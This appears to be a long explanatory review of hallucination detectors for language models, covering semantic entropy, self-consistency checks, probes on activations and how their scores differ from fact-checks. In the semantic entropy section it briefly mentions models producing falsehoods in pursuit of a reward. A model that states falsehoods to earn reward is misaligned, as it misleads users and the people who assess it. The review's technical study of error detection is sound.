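# What hallucination-detector scores can show, and how to report them

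## What a hallucination detector reports and what a fact-check reports

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they are wrong. Researchers call it a hallucination when an answer contains something false or something its source does not support. A hallucination detector gives an answer, or part of one, a score that rises with the risk of such an error. Developers use these scores to filter answers and compare models. The score is evidence about the answer, whereas in a fact-check someone compares a stated claim with identified evidence and reaches a verdict that others can inspect.

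Suppose a user asks a model for the birth year of the mathematician Emmy Noether, and the model replies "1884". The correct year is 1882. A detector gives the reply a score of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the cut-off of 0.5 at which it would mark an answer as suspect. This low score does not show that the answer is right, and what it does show depends on what the detector measured. If the detector put the question to the model ten times and compared the replies, as detectors that use semantic entropy do, the score shows that the model keeps giving the same year. If it compared the reply with a web page, the score shows that the page also gives 1884.

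A detector that compares replies can flag a wrong date when the replies disagree, but not when the model keeps repeating the same one, as with 1884. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so a detector could pick up the disagreement.

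### Hallucination, factual correctness and faithfulness

An answer is factually correct if its claims are true, and faithful if a given source or reference text supports them, whether or not that text is true. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hallucination as content that is either false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. This broad definition is awkward because an answer can be factually correct without being faithful, or the reverse.

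A claim can be true even if the source doesn't support it. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives the example of a news article on asylum seekers that mentions only a "Mr Juncker". The machine-written summary begins "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A faithfulness grader would mark the job title and first name as hallucinated because neither appears in the article, but both were correct, so a grader of factual correctness would pass them, and readers may well find them helpful.

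An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where, according to the document, they took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document. Mars would have been a false answer that the document fully supported.

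Part of the trouble is that the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document, and used "factual hallucination" for added information that happens to be correct. Later work on models that answer questions from memory extended the term to falsehoods in general.

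Liu and colleagues give an example of this. A passage given to the model places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues propose that each study state which reference determines what is true, which part of it the model can see, and how to settle conflicts between sources. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. A claim can also be "unknown", which is not enough to make the output a hallucination for Liu and colleagues, whereas Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported claim as one.

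Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. Bang and colleagues would keep the term for text inconsistent with the user's input or the model's training data, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false because it is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so they would not call it a hallucination. They separate the two problems because teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces invention but adds no knowledge. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, base their definition on expressed confidence instead. They do not count a wrong answer as a hallucination if it openly expresses doubt, because the doubt gives the reader a cue to check.

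Both proposals serve people who repair models. Someone who gets the Tokyo answer mostly needs to know that it is wrong, and can rarely search the training data. The two-part definition suits that person better, but it requires every study to state which part it measured.

### From answer to flag, from claim to verdict

The two procedures part ways at the first step.

| Step | Detector | Fact-check |
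|---|---|---|
| Input | The reply "1884", usually with the question | One claim: Noether's birth year is 1884 |
| Work | A program computes a signal, such as the agreement among ten replies | A checker looks for evidence, such as biographies |
| Finding | A score: 0.08 | A comparison: the biographies give 1882 |
| Decision | The score is below the threshold of 0.5, so no flag | The evidence refutes the claim |
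| What the reader gets | A number, or the absence of a mark | A verdict with its sources and reasons |

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test detectors, describes a detector as a function of the input, the generated output and any available evidence. Many detectors use no outside evidence, and *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that these can measure only the model's confidence or its consistency with itself. Detectors that look for disagreement therefore cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) explains, and the 1884 answer is such an error.

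Other detectors do receive a source text and score an answer's faithfulness to it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents one such detector and warns that a high score means consistency with the supplied document, not real-world truth. Because this score rises with consistency, a reader has to reverse it before comparing it with a risk score. Given the Mars document, such a detector should pass the answer "Mars".

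The last step is to apply a threshold chosen by whoever runs the detector. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.05 flags the 1884 answer, though the model and the facts about Noether haven't changed.

A fact-check starts by isolating a claim that evidence could settle. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives "cubist art is beautiful" as an example of a statement that evidence can't settle. The checker then retrieves evidence, reaches a verdict and justifies it. The survey illustrates this with a claim from a 2020 presidential debate, in which Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. PolitiFact rated the claim false. It put the gain under Trump at about 450,000 before the pandemic, and the gain under Obama and Biden at 916,000, counting from the start of the recovery from the Great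 Recession. Readers can dispute that starting point because PolitiFact published it.

*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), requires member organisations to identify their significant evidence in enough detail for readers to repeat the check, except where naming a source would endanger someone. They must also set out relevant evidence on both sides of the claim.

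A fact-check can still be wrong. Guo and colleagues prefer the verdicts "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" for automated systems, because the system often has not assessed the evidence itself. Unlike a score, a fact-check gives other people a record they can use to find the mistake.

Automated claim checking falls between a hallucination detector and a fact-check. The software splits an answer into claims and compares each with retrieved documents, which is a good part of what a human checker does. The result is close to a fact-check if the program shows the passages and explains how they bear on the claim, but if it shows only a number, such as 0.08, the reader has a detector score, no matter how much checking the program did.

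### Why people use detectors

Professional fact-checkers can spend several hours or days on one claim, according to Guo and colleagues. A birth year is quicker to check, but even at five minutes each, ten thousand such answers would take one person about five months, while a program can score them overnight.

Sometimes there is also no evidence to check an answer against. Müller and colleagues write that checks against a reference give precise, auditable judgements but need a suitable body of texts, which most open-ended advice and forecasting lacks. A detector that works without a reference can score those answers too. Many detectors need only a model's input and output text, so they work even on models whose internals the developer keeps private.

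Detectors are cheap compared with a human fact-checker. But Belikova and Rykov note that the methods that need only text may still require calls to a second model that acts as judge, document retrieval or repeated generation. Generating ten replies to one question costs roughly ten times as much as generating one.

Papers that introduce detectors tend to make modest claims about what the scores are for. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) presents its detector as a way to flag unsupported claims for human review, and warns against using it to certify an answer as true. *HALT* (2026) recommends that in safety-critical settings people review the unflagged answers as well as the flagged ones. Following that advice strictly would remove most of the saving in labour, though reviewers could still use the scores to decide where to look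 first.

### Two senses of "diagnostic"

The word "diagnostic" attaches easily to detector scores, and it can mean two quite different things.

A diagnostic test result changes the probability that a patient has a disease and prompts a next step. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, use the example of PSA density, the blood level of a protein from the prostate divided by the volume of the gland. Men at or above a cut-off have a biopsy, and men below it avoid one. The biopsy, not the PSA density, establishes whether a man has cancer. *Targeted test evaluation* calls a test a "triage test" if its result determines which patients undergo the existing test. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* describes how a physician starts with the probability of disease for similar patients, then raises it after a positive result or lowers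 it after a negative one.

A flag on an answer can work in the same way. It suggests the answer is more likely to be wrong than we thought, and someone then checks the claim. If the detector is any good, a low score on the 1884 answer should make the user a little more confident in it, but far from certain. The analogy is limited because a clinic follows up with a biopsy, whereas many people who see a detector score have arranged no second test. Without one, they can only suspect that a flagged answer is wrong.

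Engineers call a signal diagnostic if it shows where a system fails, so that they can repair it. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models in environments whose true state is fully specified, to isolate the conditions that trigger hallucination and direct remedies at them. Kim and colleagues propose that a developer take a question the model got wrong and ask it again in about ten equivalent phrasings. If any phrasing gets the right answer, the model can reach the knowledge, and changing the prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs an outside source or further training.

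A detector's scores can help find patterns of error even when they are poor evidence about any single answer. If a detector flags many correct answers, one flag means little. But if it flags dates often and place names rarely, a developer has reason to investigate how the model handles dates, provided that the detector isn't simply more prone to false alarms about them.

### Counting right and wrong flags

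Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on answers that another procedure has already labeled "hallucinated" or "sound". Here are invented figures for 200 answers.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 136 | 146 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Prevalence is the true share of hallucinated answers in the set, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it does not flag, here 136 of 160, or 85%. The 24 sound answers it flags are false positives, and the 10 hallucinated answers it misses, including the 1884 answer, are false negatives. The chance that a flagged answer is hallucinated is a separate measure, called the positive predictive value, which changes with prevalence.

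Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as well as the detector. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more of the 40 but also wrongly flags more of the 160. Monaghan and colleagues advise choosing the threshold based on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For a tool that answers questions about drug doses, a missed error may do far more harm than an unnecessary check.

The columns can be wrong as well as the rows. Monaghan and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the biopsy is always right, and the table above relies on the same assumption about its labels. The correct column also depends on what the study measures. The summary that supplied Juncker's first name belongs in the left column if the study measures faithfulness and in the right column if it measures factual correctness. A reply of "I don't know" doesn't clearly belong in either column.

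The user who reads "1884" wants to know whether to believe it, a researcher with the table wants to know whether the detector works, and a developer wants to know how often the model is wrong. All three start with the same scores. Which conclusions about the answer, the detector and the model can those scores support?

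## Scores based on agreement among a model's own answers

Detectors that compare several answers a model gives to the same question need no source text or labelled examples. The best known uses semantic entropy, a measure introduced in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on question answering, arithmetic problems and short biographies.

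### Semantic entropy step by step

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different replies. Farquhar and colleagues generated ten replies to each question at a setting that allows less likely tokens. They generated one more at a setting that favours the most likely tokens, took it as the model's best answer, and graded it as right or wrong.

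A program then groups the replies that mean the same thing. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which the program checks using a second language model. For example, as replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" imply each other, so they count as one answer. A reply that matches no existing group starts a new one.

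The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If p is the share of replies in a group, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose ten replies about Emmy Noether's birth year split into seven for 1882, two for 1884 and one for 1885. With natural logarithms, the groups contribute 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250, 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 and 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, which add up to about 0.80. The unit is the nat. Ten replies that all differed would give the maximum, about 2.30.

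Now suppose all ten replies are 1884, which is wrong. There is one group with p = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so H = 0, the lowest possible score. Ten replies of 1882 would also give 0, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups, not the true year.

Semantic entropy describes how the replies divide, so a score of 0.80 nats does not mean an 80% risk of error. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, divide the entropy by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. The 7-2-1 split then scores 0.65, and ten identical replies score 1. This score still describes only how the replies divide, although it looks more like a probability. Bouchard and Chauhan also point out that semantic entropy gives one value to the whole set of replies. A user who received 1882 and a user who received 1885 would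 therefore see the same score, even though only one of them has the wrong year.

The calculation above counts replies. Another version weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its replies, which requires access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well. For longer texts, they split a biography into separate claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, drew three new answers to each question, and averaged the entropies. Without this step, two versions of a biography would appear to conflict if one mentioned the person's family and the other mentioned their job.

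Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with the random seed. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. They excluded errors that a model repeats because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions, along with falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. They wrote that the method "does not guarantee factuality". The term "confabulation" can cause confusion when comparing papers, because Kim and colleagues use it in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist through every rewording of the question.

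### Other scores that use only the model's output

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores each sentence of a particular answer by checking it against other answers from the same model. In the paper's experiment, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages about people, then 20 further versions of each. In one variant of the method, a language model answers whether each further version supports a sentence from the original. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 versions support a sentence and 5 do not, it scores 0.25. Other variants compare the texts by shared word sequences, by similarity of meaning or by the probability that they contradict each other.

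Manakul and colleagues describe this as a way to "fact-check" replies without an external database. It is a detector in the sense used here because the 20 extra versions come from the same model as the sentence and are not independent evidence about the person.

A graph-based score treats each reply as a point and links every pair with a weight for how similar their meanings are. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version. It adds up max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix built from those weights, which gives a rough count of the distinct meanings. If every pair were either fully similar or fully different, ten identical replies would score 1 and the 7-2-1 split would score exactly 3. A 4-3-3 split would also score 3, although its entropy would be different. Real similarities fall between these extremes, so the score can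 fall between whole numbers.

Token-probability scores need only one reply. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, a model completing "Lionel Messi is a" is likely to put most of its probability on "footballer". When completing "John Smith is a", it has little information and spreads the probability over many occupations, so whichever word it draws has a good chance of being false. A detector can average the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, or take the largest one to catch a single improbable token in a sentence. Bouchard and Chauhan note that this takes only simple arithmetic and no extra generation, but that many commercial services do not return the probabilities. A model may also spread its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", even though all three name the same city. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping replies by meaning.

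In P(True), the model rates its own answer. Farquhar and colleagues show it a list of answers it has generated, followed by its best answer, and ask whether that answer is true or false. Their prompt also includes up to 20 solved examples. Other versions show the model only the answer being rated. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true", so a reader must reverse it to get a risk score.

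### The case that agreement is not correctness

Chen and colleagues describe these scores in order to argue against them. Theirs is a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and its subtitle calls uncertainty quantification for language models "just unsupervised clustering". The argument runs as follows:

1. The mainstream methods score a question by how the model's outputs, or its internal states, group together.
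2. Grouping without labels can show how tight and how separate the groups are. It cannot show whether a group corresponds to anything real.
3. Models give some wrong answers as steadily as right ones.
4. A tight group around a false answer therefore scores the same as a tight group around a true one, so the methods measure internal consistency and not correctness.

The first premise holds for semantic entropy by construction, and it fits the graph score well, since a standard clustering technique uses the same eigenvalues. It fits P(True) less well because, as Chen and colleagues concede, P(True) does not group replies. They say it tests whether an answer falls within a high-confidence region of the model's internal states. Their evidence is a plot for one model on one dataset in which high-rated and low-rated answers are separated. This evidence is weak, because a rating that a model computes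 internally would probably produce some such separation whatever it was based on. But the conclusion does not depend on the plot, because P(True) has no access to the facts beyond what the model has stored, so a model that has stored the wrong year can rate it as true.

Chen and colleagues exempt three kinds of method from the clustering claim. The first is token-level entropy and perplexity (a measure of how improbable the text was for the model), which they say perform poorly on free-form answers. The second is ensembles, which compare several independently trained models and which few can afford. The third is supervised classifiers, such as probes trained on a model's internal states, which learn from answers already labelled right or wrong. Chen and colleagues still hold that using any score without grounding in external truth, including one computed from a single reply, confuses stability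 with truth, so their exemption for token probabilities does not cover this objection.

They also compared which questions each method flags as most uncertain, using the model Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of science questions. For each pair of methods, they report the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions flagged by both methods divided by the number flagged by at least one.

| Pair of methods | Overlap in the most uncertain 10% | Shared questions if each list had 100 |
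|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | about 15 |
| Semantic entropy and graph score | 0.134 | about 24 |
| Graph score and P(True) | 0.224 | about 37 |

Semantic entropy and P(True) agree barely more often than chance, since two lists of 100 drawn at random from 1,000 questions would share about 10. A reviewer with time to check only the most suspect tenth would check mostly different answers depending on the detector. This casts some doubt on the paper's claim that the methods are "philosophically identical". If they all measured internal consistency, their lists should overlap more.

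Chen and colleagues argue that a safeguard has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and they are clearly right for the user who reads "1884". They consider the objection that an uncertainty score is supposed to measure the model's beliefs, so a score of 0 for ten identical wrong answers is accurate and the fault lies in the model. They accept that such a score is useful to researchers who study models, but not as a safeguard.

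The claim that the methods are "fundamentally blind to factual reality" goes too far, though. A score can correlate with correctness without measuring it directly, much as PSA density correlates with prostate cancer without detecting it directly. The strength of the correlation depends largely on how many of a model's errors are stable, meaning that the model repeats the same wrong answer. Several research groups have now counted these errors.

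### How often a model repeats the same error

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets, generally with ten replies per question. Among the questions on which the model hallucinated, the share with a semantic entropy of 0, meaning that all the replies fell into a single group, ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous trivia questions to 99% on summaries of financial texts.

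The 99% partly reflects how Pawar and colleagues grouped replies. They converted each reply to a vector and grouped replies whose vectors were similar enough, rather than checking whether the replies implied each other. Two financial summaries that differ in a single figure can easily pass that test. On the same summaries with GPT-5.4, a score that kept the degrees of similarity instead of grouping replies reached an AUROC of 0.750, against 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. (AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one, with 0.5 for guessing.) So at least some of those replies did differ, and the grouping was too coarse to register it. Whether the replies agree or the grouping misses their differences, the detector as built does not flag the error.

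A stricter count gives a smaller figure. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten replies to each question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten replies were identical. This count excludes errors that the model repeated in different words. The 12% and 99% figures differ because the model, task and grouping rule differ, so no single figure for the blind spot would mean much.

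Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how detectors cope with these errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled replies all meant the same as the model's best answer and that answer was wrong. They then measured each detector twice, once with only self-consistent errors among the wrong answers and once with only inconsistent ones. These are the ranges over four models and two datasets:

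| Score | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

Semantic entropy performs far worse on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the replies agree. The other two rows are more informative because neither score compares the meanings of sampled replies in this test, yet both also do worse on these errors. A model that keeps giving a wrong answer therefore also tends to give it with high probability and to rate it as true.

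Tan and colleagues found that as Qwen and Llama models grew larger, their inconsistent errors fell sharply while their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that relies on disagreement among a model's own answers can therefore find a smaller share of a larger model's errors. A second model from another family could help detect self-consistent errors, because it would often disagree with the first. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

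The source of the errors also matters. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, which models learn from human writing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on this set for semantic entropy computed from five replies per question. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average (0.115, against 0.060 for correct answers), but the two distributions overlapped too much for the difference to be useful in practice.

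Long answers add another problem because a model builds on what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared the first fabricated claim in a run with the fabrications that directly followed it. In four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the later claims, which outnumbered the first claims by nearly four to one. If a biography names a university its subject never attended, the detector is more likely to flag the university than the invented degree and professors that follow.

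Telling a model that it may decline to answer also leaves some errors that detectors miss. Kim and colleagues invited two models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Among cases in which the model had not answered correctly, the share of errors that persisted through every rewording of the question fell from 36% to 4%, mostly because the models admitted doubt instead. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed, on average, half of the remaining persistent errors.

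All these counts measure how many errors were stable, but a user who has a stable answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were incorrect. On questions like those, an answer repeated ten times would be correct only slightly more than half the time. On questions that a model nearly always gets right, a repeated answer would usually be correct, but mostly because the questions were easy.

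### Right answers that vary

Disagreement can also be harmless. Pawar and colleagues give the example of asking a model how many people sit on a criminal jury. The model can correctly answer 6, 7, 12 or 15, since the rules differ between jurisdictions. A model that gives all four across its replies will get a high score even though none of them is wrong.

The same thing happens when a question asks for any one of several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If five replies name the Royalists and five the Parliamentarians, all ten are correct, but semantic entropy is about 0.69 nats, not far below the 0.80 of the 7-2-1 split. If ten replies to a request for a desert animal each name a different desert animal, the score is 2.30, the maximum for ten replies.

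A detector can count replies as different even when they do not conflict. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century" but not the reverse, so a test that requires implication in both directions puts them in separate groups. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998, and their method predicted a confabulation.

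A system trained to predict error rates from entropy has the same problem. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man has two defensible answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. The system predicted a 73.8% chance of error for this question.

To measure the effect, *Why Don't You Know?* built 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. The study used 16 methods to discard suspect answers from five models, and scored each method by how much of the possible gain in quality it achieved. A score of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. All 16 methods scored lower on the questions with several right answers than on those with one. Semantic entropy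 fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The largest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262, was for a method that asks the model to state its confidence in words.

Missing details lowered the uncertainty scores, contrary to what the jury example would suggest. This is probably because a model often settles on one reading of a vague question and repeats it, when it should have asked what the user meant. The study counted any such answer as wrong. Ambiguity can therefore cause a false alarm if the model's replies spread over the possible readings, or hide an error if they stick to one.

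### What the correlation supports

Agreement still goes with correctness on many tasks. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. They counted every wrong answer as an error, including the stable ones that the method cannot catch, so the 0.790 already reflects those misses. On their own question sets, Bouchard and Chauhan found that consistency and token-probability scores consistently beat language-model judges, though the best individual score varied by dataset.

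In theory, agreement should correlate somewhat with correctness, at least for certain models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that a base model, one trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, should usually be calibrated over meanings. If 70% of its replies to a question share one meaning, then over many such questions that meaning should be right about 70% of the time. The theory gives no reason to expect this of models later trained with reinforcement learning, as most chatbots are, and it predicts that step-by-step reasoning before the answer, which many chatbots now do, can break the calibration. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, ordinary semantic entropy on GPT-5.4 ranged from 0.481 to 0.624 over the seven datasets, well below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for older models. The tasks and the grouping method also differed,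 so the newer model may not be the whole explanation.

Token probabilities can help detect some hallucinations that agreement misses. Pawar and colleagues built a score that adds the average uncertainty over tokens to the variation in confidence between replies, and applied it where all the replies fell into one group. On six of seven datasets, the typical hallucinated answer scored higher than the typical sound one. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median sound answer. An uninformative score would put about 50% there, so this score is useful at the lower end of that range but not at the upper end.

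A developer can also train the model itself to phrase its answers in more varied ways. Li and colleagues did this and found that the meaning of the answers then varied mainly when the model was hallucinating. On trivia questions, one form of this training raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct from 0.778 to 0.816. This modest gain is available only to people who can retrain the model.

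Chen and colleagues respond to this defence by arguing that good averages come from easy cases, in which the model's answers are inconsistent and wrong, while the detector misses errors that the model repeats consistently. The results of Tan and colleagues support this argument. A detector that scores 0.9 on one kind of error and 0.45 on another can have a respectable average, but that average will drop if the second kind becomes more common.

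The correlation supports using the scores to rank answers. Someone who has 10,000 answers and can check 500 will usually find more errors by starting with the highest scores than by picking at random, provided that the questions resemble those on which the detector did well. With an AUROC of 0.79, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one about four times in five. A high score is a reason to check an answer, but the user should first ask whether the question has only one correct answer. A low score shows that the model gives this answer consistently, and it should raise the user's confidence only as far as consistent answers have proved right on similar questions.

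A safety check that accepts an answer whenever ten replies match would accept a wrong dose if the model gave it all ten times. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for clinicians, nevertheless describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Its weaker claim, that an answer is "more trustworthy" when the samples agree, is fair on average.

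## Scores from trained probes, judge models and source texts

Comparing replies cannot show that 1884 is wrong if the model gives that year every time. Some detectors instead use the model's internal activity, a text about Noether or a second language model.

| Detector | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model's activations on an answer | The output of a classifier trained on labelled statements | A number from 0 to 1 |
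| Geometric statistic | The model's activations or attention | A fixed formula, with no training | A number on no fixed scale |
| Source comparison | The answer and a source text | Similarity or entailment | Usually a number from 0 to 1 |
| LLM judge | The answer, with or without a source | A second model's reply to a grading prompt | A label, rating or probability |
| Claim checker | The answer and a set of documents or a search engine | Separate claims, evidence for each, and a comparison | A verdict on each claim |

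### Probes trained on activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, known as activations or hidden states. A probe takes one such vector, h, and estimates whether the text is true. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for most statements labelled true and close to 0 for most labelled false. Subtracting p from 1 gives a risk score.

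In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, an early and much-copied probe. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, mostly from tables of facts. For example, the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" has a false counterpart that gives the number as 34, taken from another row of the table. They fed each sentence to a language model, recorded the 4,096 activations at one layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether the sentence was true. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so memorising facts about that topic could not help. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

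The probe was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated itself. Its accuracy on 245 of these ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the layer. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe classified about 70% of them as true, although human judges had judged fewer than half to be true. Azaria and Mitchell then used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold, which raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%. The new thresholds averaged more than 0.8, so at the average threshold a sentence with an output of 0.8 would count as false. Although the output looks like a probability, it should not be read as one until it has been checked against observed error rates.

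### What a probe learns

Training favours any pattern in the activations that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth, a set of model answers that people have labelled for faithfulness to a source. When LLaMA-2 7B wrote text from structured data, 86% of its outputs contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that flags every text written from structured data and nothing else. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.712 without using the content of the answers, slightly higher than SAPLMA's 0.704.

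A probe can easily learn the same rule. Dubanowska and colleagues trained one to recognise the structured-data task from the activations, and it made no ranking errors on the test set. When they trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, overall AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. But the result depends heavily on the benchmark. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for SAPLMA on HaluBench.

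Probes may also pick up on wording instead of truth. Dubanowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAPLMA's accuracy dropped to chance on negated versions of the original sentences. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false without using activations, from six surface features that included length, hedging and the number of negations. The AUROC was 0.715, and it fell to 0.592 without the negation features. A probe trained on those answers could therefore get a respectable score largely by detecting words like "not".

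Probes do seem to detect some signal beyond these shortcuts. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer could not predict the label. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on two other question sets. At 0.57, a right answer gets a higher risk score than a wrong one in about 43 of 100 pairs. The probes beat conventional ones in five of six comparisons, although the two kinds also read activations at different tokens, which may account for part of the gain.

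A probe's signal may reflect whether the model is recalling something it has stored, rather than whether what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues for this interpretation. When a model draws on real knowledge about a subject and still gets the answer wrong, its internal processing resembles that for a correct answer. On such errors in LLaMA, detectors reached AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.69. If a model has stored a good deal about Emmy Noether but has her birth year as 1884 instead of 1882, a probe could easily miss the error.

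The signal also depends on how a statement is phrased. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences with an AUROC of at least 0.96 using Llama 3.1 8B. Performance fell as they added typos, rearranged the words or translated the sentences. They trained new probes on the altered sentences, so the drop was not simply due to testing a probe on unfamiliar text.

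In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text also detected hallucinated content written by other models. Those probes therefore cannot rely only on an awareness inside the model that wrote the text. This is hard to reconcile with Azaria and Mitchell's title, which suggests that a probe picks up a model's awareness of its own falsehoods.

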